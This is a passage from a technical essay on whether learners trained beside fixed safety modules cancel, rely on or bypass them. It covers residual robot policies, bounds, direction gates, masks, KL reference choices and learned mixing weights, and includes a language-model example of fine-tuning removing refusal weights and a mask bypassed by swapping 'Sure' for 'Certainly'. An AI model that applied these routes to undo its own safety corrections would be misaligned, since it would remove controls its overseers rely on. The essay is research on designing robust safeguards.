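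Adaptive controllers can also have anchors. In *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, Karafyllis and Krstic (2024) analyse a simple system that drifts away from zero at an unknown rate. The controller strengthens its response as long as the system is away from zero, so the response can grow without limit if an outside disturbance never dies down. A popular remedy, *σ-modification*, makes the learned response decay at a steady rate, which pulls it toward zero much as the cost λu² pulls down the vehicle's command.

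The leak keeps the response within bounds, but the system may no longer return to zero. In one of Karafyllis and Krstic's examples, the system starts at 0.5 and, by their formula, comes to rest at about 0.31, even with no outside disturbance. They consider this offset a weakness, partly because its size depends on the unknown drift rate. The designer of a safety module would welcome such an offset but would have the same difficulty choosing its size.

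### A parallel in reward shaping

Reinforcement learning has a similar, well-known theorem about additions to the reward. Designers sometimes use *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how this can go wrong with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and arriving has a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so repeating this forever is better than arriving. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998 in which a learner drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

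Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one type of bonus never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. If the potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal and there is no discount, the bicycle gains 3 for a step forward and loses 3 for a step back. Going forward and back now costs 2, the same as with no bonus at all.

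The reason is that the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. Over an endless run with discounting and bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends on where the learner started, not on what it did, so it can't affect which policy is best.

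The two theorems show that different things stay unchanged. A bonus of this type leaves the learner's best policy unchanged, so a designer can later remove the bonus without harm. With an added correction, the best *executed* behaviour is unchanged, but only because the learner's own policy has shifted by −m, and that shift remains if someone removes the correction.

In both cases, the addition can still affect how learning proceeds. Wiewiora (2011) proves that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without bonuses whose initial estimates of the returns already include the potentials. Similarly, the offset vehicle's speeds during training match those of a car that started from a lower command.

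Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. The course notes *Reward Shaping* explain that potential-based terms are the only additions that preserve the optimal policies, under an assumption about the possible transitions between states. A penalty for every moment spent above a speed of 3 does not have this form, so it can change what the learner ends up doing. A designer who wants safe behaviour to survive training therefore has a reason to put safety into the reward as well as into a module.

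### Whether training reaches the optimum

Neither the substitution proof nor the shaping theorem guarantees that a learner will find the best policy. The vehicle's error shrinks steadily because its loss has a simple shape. Hu and Lessard give convergence rates for a wider class of functions, but neural network losses generally fall outside it.

Whether the learner finds a way to cancel the offset depends heavily on the shape of the reward. Suppose the vehicle earns 1 when its speed is between 4.9 and 5.1, and nothing otherwise. The offset slows it to 3, where slightly higher speeds also earn nothing, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The learner must find the reward by chance. If it varies its command at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, it will hit the rewarded range about once in 17,000 attempts. The best possible score is the same as before, but a training run of ordinary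 length might never reach it.

Silver and colleagues found that this effect can be large. In a simple pushing task, networks reached nearly perfect success both with and without the fixed controller, but those without it needed about ten times as much data to reach 90%. In a harder task, the robot had to drag a block with a hook, using noisy readings of both objects' positions. The fixed controller alone succeeded about 15% of the time. A network that learned from scratch made no real progress, while one that learned on top of the controller reached about 80%.

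Here the fixed part made rewarded behaviour easier to find. A safety module may make unsafe behaviour harder to find, if the learner never gets close enough to discover that the behaviour is rewarded. The module's effect could then last through a whole training run. But this protection would depend on the learner exploring little, and a longer run or more random variation could end it.

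## Residual policies in robotics and limits on the learner

Roboticists have been training networks on top of fixed controllers since at least 2018. With a residual policy, the robot executes the sum of the controller's action and the network's, and receives a reward for the result. Training adjusts only the network, whose output usually starts at or near zero. These experiments therefore show what a learner does when it is free to cancel the controller's action.

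Two groups independently developed the method in 2018, and both used it to improve controllers that were good but flawed. In one of Silver and colleagues' tasks, a controller written for pushing an ordinary block had to push one with less than a fifth of the friction. It often shoved the block off the table and succeeded about 45% of the time. Adding a network raised the success rate to nearly 100%. In another task, they turned up the controller's gains until the arm overshot and oscillated. That controller succeeded about half the time, but with a network added, it reached 100% after roughly a million simulated steps.

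Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, tested a real robot arm on inserting a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. Their hand-written controller succeeded in all 20 trials when the standing blocks were straight, but in only 2 of 20 when they were misaligned. After about three hours of training, the controller and the learned network together succeeded in 15 of 20 misaligned trials. The network had learned to nudge the blocks gently in the right direction.

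One experiment by Johannink and colleagues closely resembles the offset vehicle. They added a random disturbance with a constant average to every command, so it tended to push the arm in the same direction. In simulation, a stronger push made the hand-written controller much worse, while the controller and learner together earned about the same return at every strength. Johannink and colleagues explain that the learner "can learn to simply counteract the bias". They measured the return, not how far the network's output had shifted, so some of the recovery may instead come from movements that tolerate a push.

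Roboticists consider the bias a defect and want the learner to remove it by overruling the flawed controller. The same freedom also lets a learner cancel a safe controller.

### A network that pushes against its controller

In *Residual MPC*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much a learner opposes the fixed controller that makes a humanoid robot walk. A hundred times a second, the controller uses a physical model to plan the robot's next movements and calculate the joint torques (turning forces). A network adds its own leg torques, multiplied by 0.1. The researchers compared the directions of the two sets of torques using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The learned torques generally pointed against the controller's, and were almost directly opposite just before a foot landed.

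A cosine similarity near −1 means that the network's torques pointed almost opposite to the controller's, but not that they cancelled them, because the measure ignores size. This opposition extended by about 78% the range of forward speeds that the simulated robot could follow. The controller had no rule against knee collisions, which happened in fast turns, but the reward penalized them, and the network learned to prevent them.

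The network did this without receiving the controller's torques as an input. Its inputs were the robot's state, the phase of the gait and a single number from the controller's planning. A learner that receives the state can often predict the fixed part's output from it, so hiding that output is weak protection against cancellation.

Even so, much of the controller's influence survived. Jeon and colleagues trained another network with the same rewards but no controller, and it learned to glide across the floor by tapping its feet rapidly, which probably exploits a quirk of the simulator. The combined policy walked in clear steps at the controller's rhythm. It also received more reward than the gliding policy, so the result doesn't show that a controller's influence can survive when the reward favors removing it. It does suggest that the controller can determine which of several possible gaits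 the training finds.

After training, they also doubled the controller's setting for how high the feet should swing, from 7.5 to 15 centimetres, a value the network had never trained with. The combined policy lifted its feet higher and crossed steps that had previously caught them. By the criterion used for the offset vehicle, the network had not learned to make the controller irrelevant, because changing the controller still changed the output.

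### Training with and without a bound

The simplest way to keep a learner from cancelling the fixed part is to limit how much it can add to that part's output. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) does this for robot policies trained on demonstrations. It freezes each policy and trains a small network to add corrections, rewarding the network only for completing the task. A squashing function keeps the network's output between −1 and 1, and multiplying by a constant α narrows the range to ±α.

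They also introduced the network gradually. At each step, the robot adds the network's action with probability ε and otherwise uses the frozen policy alone. The probability rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the first H steps of training. These are the settings for one of their two frozen policies, a Behavior Transformer:

| Simulated task | Success of frozen policy | Bound α | Steps H until the network is always on |
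|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one cube on another | 71% | 0.03 | 1 million |
| Insert a peg with 3 mm clearance | 15% | 0.3 | 8 million |
| Turn on an unfamiliar tap | 41% | 0.2 | 500,000 |
| Push an unfamiliar chair | 18% | 0.2 | 4 million |
| Open a door | 78% | 0.3 | 100,000 |
| Reposition a pen | 65% | 0.3 | 100,000 |
| Hammer a nail | 23% | 0.3 | 100,000 |
| Move a ball to a target | 20% | 0.2 | 100,000 |

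With both measures, success became nearly perfect on all eight tasks. The same kind of network without them did poorly when added to the Behavior Transformer, and improved results on three of six tasks when added to a stronger frozen policy. Yuan and colleagues give two reasons. Early in training, random additions threw the robot so far off course that it never completed the task, which left the network no reward to learn from. Without a bound, the network's actions also often grew larger than the frozen policy's and destroyed that policy's behaviour.

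This differs from cancellation because the frozen policy's behaviour earned reward, so the substitution proof gives no reason to expect training to remove it. The unbounded network overwhelmed it anyway, because the network's training signal was too sparse and noisy. A safety correction could be lost in the same way even if keeping it would earn more reward.

On the cube and chair tasks, the researchers tried every combination of the two measures, the bound and the gradual introduction. Adding a network with neither measure did not improve the frozen policy enough. The bound was essential. The gradual introduction mainly made learning faster, although introducing the network too quickly could make training fail completely. The exact bound mattered less. Any α from 0.03 to 0.1 led to similar final success with the cubes, as did any α from 0.1 to 0.5 with the chair. Larger bounds slowed learning,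 and bounds that were too small could lower the final success rate. Only the bound limits the network permanently, because the gradual introduction ends after H steps.

### How much of a correction a bound preserves

Bounding the offset vehicle's whole command to 0.5 would leave a car that barely moves. Instead, the designers can freeze the old command of 5 along with the module and let a new learner add a term r of at most 0.5 in either direction:

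speed = 5 − 2 + r, with −0.5 ≤ r ≤ 0.5

The car can now reach 3.5 at most. Without the module, the frozen command would give 5, so at least 1.5 of the original correction of 2 remains, which is 75%. This holds for any reward and any length of training. For a bound b and a correction of size |m|, the share that must survive is

1 − b/|m|

and with a bound of 2 or more, the guarantee disappears.

The limit must apply to what the learner adds. Multiplying the learner's output by 0.1, as Jeon and colleagues do, doesn't prevent cancellation unless something else caps the output, because an output of 20 would still cancel a correction of 2. Without a cap, the scaling only makes cancellation slower or harder.

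A separate bound for each joint can also protect less than it seems to. Suppose a correction of total length 2 is spread evenly across a robot's 12 joints, so that each joint receives about 0.58. A learner that can add up to 0.5 at each joint can cancel about 87% of the correction, leaving 13%. If the length of the learner's whole addition is limited to 0.5 instead, at least 75% of the correction remains.

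Even a sound bound on actions does not bound their consequences. A car that drives half a metre per second too fast is five metres further along after ten seconds. In the cube task, additions of at most 0.03 raised success from 71% to nearly perfect. If such small changes can turn a failed placement into a successful one, they could presumably also turn a near miss into a collision. The designers would have to work out how far bounded additions can move the whole system over time.

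The bound limits how far the learner can undo a correction, even when the correction is mistaken. If 5 were in fact a safe speed, an unbounded learner would recover the full reward of 0, but the bounded one would be stuck at 3.5 with a reward of −2.25. Yuan and colleagues saw the same problem when a very small α limited the final success rate.

### Gates on direction and performance

Recent work adds limits that depend on the direction of the learner's corrections. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) studies robots whose bodies or surroundings suddenly change, for example when floor friction increases. A frozen policy keeps running while a small learner adds corrections to its actions. For each joint, a gate compares the signs of the correction and the frozen policy's action. The gate leaves the correction unchanged if the signs match and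 otherwise multiplies it by κ, where 0 ≤ κ < 1.

The researchers added their limits one at a time on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, after raising friction to 2.1 times its normal value. They counted the steps until the robot had recovered half of the reward it had lost:

| Limits on the learned addition | Average steps to recover |
|---|---|
| No learned addition | Over 4,500 |
| None | Over 4,500 |
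| Bound on size | 3,834 |
| Bound and direction gate | 448 |
| Also: overall strength depends on performance | 409 |
| Also: strength adjusted for each joint | 189 |

Giving the unlimited learner four times as many features did not help it recover, but with the size bound alone, the larger learner recovered in only 777 steps. In a test with 15% more body mass, removing only the direction gate from the full system lengthened recovery from 168 steps to 3,367. Opposing the frozen policy was evidently very harmful in these conditions.

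The experiment doesn't test the gate against a learner with a reason to cancel the module, because its learner trains on tracking error (the gap between intended and actual movement) and not on the reward. On the offset vehicle, a gate with κ = 0.2 would shrink an addition of 0.5 to 0.1, but without a limit on the size of its additions, the learner could still cancel the module by adding 10. Setting κ to 0 would block all opposition to the module, including any needed when the module is wrong.

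The gate relies on the frozen policy still being broadly right after the change. When the robot's motors weakened to 76% of normal strength, the gated system took 3,962 steps to recover half the loss, compared with 2,230 for a conventional adaptive controller, although the gated system earned more reward overall. A policy trained with varied dynamics earned about 35% more total reward than the gated system. These two systems differ in more than the gate, but the comparison shows how far a limited correction can fall short when the policy it corrects no longer suits the robot. Under the most severe motor faults, the robot failed with or without the learned correction.

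An earlier system from the same group ties the learner's authority more closely to need. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) reduce the strength of the learned addition by a fixed percentage at each step while performance is normal and raise it when the average reward stays low. In simulation, the addition stayed near zero before a fault, grew after the fault appeared and shrank once they removed it. Under moderate faults, the system improved returns by up to 66% for a simulated running robot and 53% for a humanoid.

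This rule would be risky with a safety module that lowers the reward. When the designers fit the module to the offset vehicle, the reward drops from 0 to −4. A rule that treats low reward as a sign of a fault would then give the learner more authority just as the module begins to work. The rule would protect the correction only if the performance measure included safety.

Jayasinghe and colleagues also move lasting corrections into the frozen policy or a fixed add-on, which frees the learner to deal with new faults. With a safety module, this could make the bound on the learner ineffective. Suppose the learner has added its full 0.5 to the vehicle's command and the engineers make that addition permanent. The learner can then add another 0.5, and after four rounds it has cancelled the safety module's whole correction of 2. Engineers who repeatedly retrain a bounded learner therefore need to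 measure the bound from the original policy each time.

### Charging the learner for taking control

A designer can also let the learner overrule the fixed policy completely but penalize it for doing so. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) gives the learner one extra action, which leaves the current step to a default policy. Choosing any other action subtracts a penalty η from the reward. The best strategy takes control only in states where the value of the learner's best action exceeds the default's expected value by more than η, counting later rewards and penalties.

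In one test world, an agent has to cross three rivers on slippery bridges. It gets a reward of -100 for falling into the water and 1 for reaching the goal. The default policy is optimal on land but moves at random on the bridges. As intended, the best strategy is to take control only on the bridges. The researchers also trained agents on Atari games with a default policy that acts at random. In Gravitar, an agent scored nearly as well as a standard agent while taking control less than 10% of the time.

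A bound limits how far the learner can move the action, whereas a penalty for taking over limits how often it does so. If the vehicle's default policy drives at a speed of 3, the reward is −4. If the learner takes over and drives at 5, the reward is 0 minus the penalty. The learner therefore takes over whenever the penalty is below 4, and once it does, none of the default's caution remains.

The learner also accepts the penalty for overruling the default in the states where doing so gains the most reward. If caution reduces reward most in dangerous states, the learner could leave 90% of steps to the default and still take over in all the dangerous ones. A large enough penalty prevents this, but it can also prevent useful learning. In a small maze where the agent had to find a key and then a treasure, a penalty of 0.03 led to the best behaviour, while at 0.05 the agent never took control.

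### Learning from the fixed controller's output

All these limits restrain a learner that may still be rewarded for undoing the correction. *Feedback-error learning* changes the training signal instead. The neuroscientist Mitsuo Kawato and colleagues developed it in the 1980s as a model of how the brain learns movements, and Jayasinghe and colleagues cite it as background to their system. A fixed feedback controller and a learner again add their outputs, but the learner uses the controller's output as its error signal. If the controller pushes left, the learner shifts its future commands to the left.

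Suppose a fixed controller adds whatever is needed to bring the vehicle to a speed of 3. With c for the controller's contribution and u for the learner's command,

c = 3 − u

new u = u + 0.2 × c

The learner's command starts at 5, so the controller contributes −2. After one update, the command is 4.6 and the contribution is −1.6. After ten updates, they are about 3.21 and −0.21. Each update multiplies the remaining distance by 0.8, as it did when the learner cancelled the offset, but now the command moves toward the safe speed. The controller contributes less because the learner's own command is closer to that speed, and the car would still drive at about 3 if someone removed the controller.

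The method needs a fixed part whose output is zero when the behaviour is right. The original offset module subtracts 2 at every speed, so a learner trained on its output would lower the command by 0.4 at each update and never stop. The learner also inherits the controller's mistakes. If the controller aims for the wrong speed, the learner will settle on that speed too, because its training signal contains no separate measure of how well the car is doing.

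## Multiplied probabilities, masks and learned mixing weights

Residual policies add actions. In a language model, adding to the logits multiplies the probabilities, so a safety module that multiplies each probability by a fixed weight is also an added correction. Write π(x) for the learner's probability of option x, s(x) for the module's weight, and Z for the sum of π × s over all options:

log(combined probability of x) = log π(x) + log s(x) − log Z

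The substitution proof also applies here as long as every weight is above zero. A learner that divides its probabilities by s and rescales them restores what the combination did before the module was added.

The learner can undo a weight as small as 0.001 by raising its own score for that option by about 6.9 relative to the others, because the logarithm of 0.001 is about −6.9. A weight of one in a million only doubles the required shift, to about 13.8. A module with weights of exactly zero is a mask, and the learner can't undo those weights because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no finite score can offset.

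How quickly training undoes a small weight depends on the kind of training. Suppose a model has two possible responses to a harmful request, comply and refuse, and gives each 50%. The module keeps the weight on refusing at 1 and lowers the weight on complying. Let q be the combined probability of complying, and let training adjust only the learner's score for complying. If complying earns 1 more reward than refusing, the slope of the average reward is q(1 − q), which is tiny when q is tiny. If the training data instead consist of examples of complying, the slope of the error score has size 1 − q, which is largest when q is tiny. With a step size of 0.1, this is how long it takes until the model again complies half the time:

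| Weight on complying | Rise in score needed | Steps, learning from examples | Steps, learning from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | about 32 | about 145 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | about 79 | about 10,100 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | about 148 | about 10 million |
| 0 | infinite | never | never |

These figures use exact slopes. In practice, reinforcement learning estimates the slopes from sampled replies, and with a weight of 0.001 only about one sample in a thousand would comply. A small weight may therefore last through a long run of reinforcement learning but disappear within a hundred steps of fine-tuning on bad examples.

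A mask sets q to zero, so the reward never pushes the learner toward or away from complying. If someone later removes the mask, the model will comply at the rate set by its untrained score for complying, which makes this a case of reliance. Learning from examples breaks down if a masked option appears among them, because the error score, −log q, is then infinite. A mask blocks only the options on its list. If it removes the token "Sure", a model can still begin a harmful answer with "Certainly", which would be bypass.

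### The reference in the KL penalty

Whether a positive weight survives reinforcement learning can depend on the reference in the KL penalty. Write q for the whole combined policy, ρ for the reference, r for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

average reward under q − β × KL(q, ρ)

Bhalla and colleagues use the standard solution to this problem:

best q(x) ∝ ρ(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

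If q\* is this distribution and W is the total we divide by to make it sum to one, the objective equals β log W − β × KL(q, q\*). The first term is constant, and KL is zero when q equals q\* and positive otherwise, so no policy scores higher than q\*.

Let π₀ be the model before fine-tuning and s the module's weights. If the reference is π₀ without the module, the best combined policy is π₀ × exp(r/β), which doesn't include s. To produce that policy with the module in place, the learner must become π₀ × exp(r/β) ÷ s, fully cancelling the module. If the reference is the starting combination, π₀ × s, the best combined policy is π₀ × s × exp(r/β), which keeps the module's weights. The learner then becomes π₀ × exp(r/β), as it would without the module.

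Take the two responses again, with π₀ = (0.5, 0.5) for complying and refusing, and s = (0.1, 0.9). The combination starts by complying 10% of the time. This is how often the system complies after training, with the module in place and after someone removes it:

| Reward advantage of complying ÷ β | Original model as reference: module on | Module removed | Starting combination as reference: module on | Module removed |
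|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 98.8% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 94% | 99.3% |

When the rewards are equal, only the penalty can move the learner. If the reference is the original model, the learner moves to (0.9, 0.1), and removing the module leaves a model that complies 90% of the time. If the reference is the starting combination, the learner doesn't change.

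A learner that ends up at π₀ × exp(r/β) ÷ s has the same policy it would have reached by training alone with a bonus of β × log(1/s(x)) for each option x. With β = 1, the bonus is 2.3 for complying and 0.1 for refusing. Training beside the module while keeping the combination close to the original model therefore amounts to rewarding the learner for whatever the module suppresses.

An engineer can easily make this mistake by adding the module to the code that generates replies but not to the reference model. The penalty then removes the module's effect. Attaching the module to the reference model as well avoids this but doesn't guarantee safety, because the module then only divides the odds of complying by nine. A large enough reward outweighs that factor, as the bottom row of the table shows, and so does a small enough β.

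### Training beside a frozen partner

Since at least 2019, language researchers have trained models by multiplying their probabilities with those of a second, frozen model, a combination called a *product of experts*. Their purpose was not safety but to keep models from learning shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Many of the contradictions in the training data contain the word "not", because the people who wrote them often negated the first sentence. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained a classifier that never saw the first sentence. It still got 61.8% right on one dataset, where always guessing the most common answer gets 34.2%.

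They froze a shortcut model of this kind, added its scores to those of a main model, trained only the main model, and removed the frozen model for testing. If the frozen model already gives the right answer a probability of 1, the main model's gradient is zero and it learns nothing from that example. The main model trains as usual when the frozen model gives every answer the same probability. It therefore mostly learns what the frozen model has not captured.

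Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tested the same idea with an artificial shortcut. They put a token in front of the second sentence that gave away the right answer 80% of the time. An ordinary model scored 86.5% with these tokens but only 69.4% when the tokens were random. A model trained alongside a frozen model whose only input was the token scored 76.3% with random tokens, close to the 78.9% of a model trained without useful tokens.

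The researchers wanted this result for a shortcut, but it would be a problem for a safety module. Suppose the training examples refuse harmful requests 90% of the time, and the learner is trained with the module whose weights are (0.1, 0.9). If the learner gives each response a probability of 50%, the combination already refuses 90% of the time, so there is no error left to correct. Without the module, the same examples would have taught the learner to refuse 90% of the time by itself. Good training data can therefore make the learner rely on the module if the module is present during training.

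Clark and colleagues also observed cancellation directly. In another artificial dataset, a second token, at the end of the sentence, showed whether the first token was informative or random. The main model received this second token, but the frozen model didn't. When the second token marked the first as random, the main model, tested alone, gave an average probability of 22.5% to the answer that the first token pointed to. An unbiased model would have given it 33%. They explain that the main model had learned to subtract the frozen model's prediction "to cancel out the bias-only model's effect". The frozen model was wrong in these cases, so cancelling its prediction improved the combination, but the main model still made the opposite error after the frozen model was removed.

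Researchers still use the method, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), the frozen partner is a weak model that finds the shortcuts by itself, so nobody has to specify them. The title of *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) states a less encouraging finding about product of experts and related methods. A model that no longer follows a shortcut may still represent it internally, which would make sense if the main model has to predict its partner's output to subtract it.

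Bhalla and colleagues bring a fixed offset into a newer kind of training. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Let D be how far training has widened the gap between their log-probabilities. With an offset c, the error score for a pair is

−log σ(βD + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The offset c measures how far an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence, already accounts for the preference. When training starts, D is zero, so training on the pair changes the model with a strength proportional to σ(0), or 0.5, without an offset and σ(−2), or about 0.12, with c = 2. If people prefer one reply over the other 80% of the time, the error is lowest when βD + c = 1.39, so each unit added to c lowers the βD that minimizes the error by one unit.

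In a test of such corrections, 5% of the training data was altered to teach Llama-3.1-8B traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence. Subtracting a score for the trait from the reward made the traits much rarer than they were under ordinary DPO. An offset representing refusal would presumably work the same way, leaving the model less likely to refuse on its own.

### When training sets the module's weight

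So far, the module's strength has been fixed. Clark and colleagues also tried letting training choose it. With b(x) for the frozen model's probabilities, they used

log(combined probability of x) = log π(x) + g × log b(x) − log Z

where the main model computes g, which can't be negative, separately for each example. In the dataset with the second token, this solved the problem. The model set g to 0.00 when the frozen part was unreliable and to about 1.9 otherwise, and the answer that the first token pointed to got 34.5%, close to the ideal.

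On a harder task, answering questions about passages that contained misleading extra sentences, training reduced the learned weight g to an average of 0.13. The model scored 42.3, about the same as a model trained without the frozen partner (42.5). It had apparently learned the shortcut itself and stopped using the partner. Clark and colleagues then added a penalty for giving the partner too little influence, which raised the average g to 5.16 and the score to 51.8. They chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, which probably inflated the score.

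In a similar case involving masks, a frozen model used to answer questions about images sometimes gave an answer zero probability, which would have ruled it out completely. The researchers added a learned amount to the frozen probabilities so that training could soften them. A safety mask with the same adjustment could no longer be relied on to rule out an action.

A learner that controls g doesn't need to represent the opposite of the correction. It can set g to zero, after which the module's signal has no effect. This is desensitisation, and it can also get around limits on authority. Suppose a safe controller commands a speed of 3, the learner commands u, and the vehicle drives at a weighted average:

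speed = w × 3 + (1 − w) × u

With w fixed at 0.9, the learner would have to command 23 to reach a speed of 5. If its commands can't exceed 10, the vehicle never goes faster than 3.7. But if training also sets w, the learner can lower w to zero and command 5.

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*. Its safe controller plans ahead within safe limits, using an approximate model of, for example, a patient's blood sugar. The weight on this controller can differ from state to state. It starts at 0.999 or more everywhere, and training adjusts it solely to raise the expected return. They prove that if the learner reaches a unique best policy, the best weight on the safe controller is zero, because mixing in any other action would move the result away from the optimum. In a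 blood-sugar simulation, the weight fell to about zero.

They consider this an advantage, because an imperfect safe controller then doesn't limit the final policy. Their results support this view. The system had no failures in its first 100 training episodes on any of four simulated tasks, and its final return matched or exceeded that of soft actor-critic, the learner's algorithm, trained without a safe controller. When they gave the safe controller a badly wrong model, the controller itself caused failures, and the system recovered by quickly lowering the weight.

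Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, got worse results with a baseline that they credit to Tian and colleagues. They report that violations rose dramatically as the weight on the safe policy fell, and they point out that training had tuned the weight only for task performance. The two groups measured different things, so the numbers in this table are comparable only within each group:

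| Simulated task | 2024: failures in first 100 episodes, learned weight | 2024: learner alone | 2026: violations during training, same method as baseline | 2026: learner alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 0 | 93.6 | 39.8 | 74.4 |
| Control blood sugar with insulin | 0 | 19.0 | 0 | 24.4 |
| Control blood sugar with two hormones | 0 | 59.4 | – | – |
| Run a chemical reactor | 0 | 99.2 | – | – |
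| Fly a quadrotor to a target | – | – | 47,149.6 | 2,437.2 |
| Walk a four-legged robot over rough ground | – | – | 960.6 | 1,895.6 |

All the figures are averages over five runs, and some results varied widely between runs. The baseline averaged 39.8 violations with the cart, with a reported standard deviation of 89.0, which is possible only if one run had 199 violations and the other four had none. On the blood-sugar task, the groups agree about safety but not about performance. Cao and colleagues' baseline had a return of −384, far below the −155 of the learner alone.

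The rewards may explain much of the disagreement about safety. In Tian and colleagues' four tasks, leaving the safe range costs at least 10,000 points, so a learner that turns the safe controller down still has a strong incentive to stay safe. Cao and colleagues also use a large penalty of this kind in the blood-sugar task, the only one where their baseline had no violations. Their rewards for the cart and the quadrotor don't penalise breaking the limits, and the walking robot loses only a little for being at the wrong height. This fits the condition that the objective must favour, or at least not punish, what the module prevents. But the groups also used different safe controllers, and the 2026 cart had much tighter limits on its position, so the rewards may not be the whole explanation.

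It is also unclear whether a learned weight caused the sharp rise in violations. In an appendix, Cao and colleagues compare several ways of setting the weight. Violations are frequent when the weight falls on a fixed schedule. With a learned weight, they report instead that the system explored poorly and barely improved. Their results are therefore good evidence that lowering the safe policy's weight can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that training will lower it too far.

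Their own method, AutoSafe, also has a trainable weight, but training controls only part of it. A monitor measures the remaining safety margin d, from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its boundary. The weight on the safe policy is

(e^(p(1 − d)) − 1) ÷ (e^p − 1)

and training chooses p between 1 and 25. With a tenth of the margin left, the safe policy gets 85% of the weight if p is 1, but only 8% if p is 25. As in the other systems, training used this freedom to reduce the module's influence. When the researchers moved the cart's target further from the position that the safe policy preferred, p rose and the safe policy's weight fell.

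AutoSafe nevertheless had no violations on any of the four tasks, and it earned far more than the baseline on three of them and slightly more on the cart. The gradual blending is meant to avoid the unstable training that abrupt takeovers can cause, but the formula provides the protection at the boundary. When d is 0, the weight is 1 for every value of p, so the system multiplies the learner's action by zero. As with a mask, no command from the learner can then change what the system does, provided the monitor measures the margin correctly and the safe policy can bring the system back.

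## Whether the learner is credited with its proposal or the executed action

When a safety module changes an action, the training software has to record either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the offset vehicle's learner commands 5, the module subtracts 2, and the car drives at 3 for a reward of −4. The software can credit that −4 to the command of 5 or to the speed of 3. The cancellation argument assumes it credits the command.

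*Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, shows how much this matters. It keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each state, and it usually picks the action with the highest entry. The vehicle makes only one choice per run, so each entry is simply the reward recorded for that action. Let the learner command any whole number from 0 to 10 and occasionally try one at random:

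| Speed commanded | Speed executed | Reward | Entry if the software records commands | Entry if it records executed speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −16 | 3 is worth −16 | 1 is worth −16 |
| 5 | 3 | −4 | 5 is worth −4 | 3 is worth −4 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 is worth 0 | 5 is worth 0 |

If the software records commands, the best entry is 7. The learner cancels the safety module by commanding 7, and the car drives at 5. If the software records executed speeds, the best entry is 5, so the learner commands 5 and the car drives at 3. The learner earns −4 every time, but the software records each −4 under a speed of 3, so the entry for 5 never falls.

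The module therefore remains effective however long training lasts. But the learner relies on the module's correction and has not learned it. The learner still proposes 5, so the car will drive at 5 if someone removes the module.

### A decision process with an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out a general theory of such cases. To the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary decision process, they add a rule that gives the probability of executing action a in state s when the learner has policy π:

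P(a | π, s)

For the offset vehicle, the probability of driving at speed a is the probability that the learner commands a + 2. The rule can depend on the learner's whole policy, not just its current proposal. It can therefore describe a supervisor who inspects a network's activations before letting it act, or one who tests the learner in one situation and intervenes in another. It also covers accidents, such as a robot damaging its own motors. A Markov decision process with such a rule is called a *modified-action Markov decision process*.

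Without an override, several training objectives lead to the same best policies. Langlois and Everitt prove that with an override they can lead to different ones. They compare four learners. Three of them keep a table and record the executed action. After each step, they move the entry for that action toward

r + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

and they differ only in the estimate:

- Q-learning uses the highest entry for the next state.
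- *Virtual Sarsa* draws an action from the learner's own policy and uses its entry, whether or not the system executes that action.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the entry for the action that the system does execute next.

The fourth learner is an *evolution strategy*, which has no such table. It tries many slightly different policies and moves toward those with the highest total reward.

The evolution strategy's objective is plain *reward maximisation*. By definition, a policy meets this objective exactly when it is the best policy with the override in place, so this learner adapts to the override.

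Q-learning solves the *Bellman optimality* equation, in which every entry equals the reward plus the discounted best entry for the next state. The override rule P doesn't appear in that equation, so the solution is the same as it would be without an override, and the learner's policy is the one that would be best if every proposal were executed. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same policy because its equation contains the learner's own policy but not the override.

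Empirical Sarsa accounts for the override on later steps but ignores it on the current one. Its entries correctly give the value of executing an action now and leaving the override in place afterwards, but the learner picks the highest entry as if its choice were certain to be executed.

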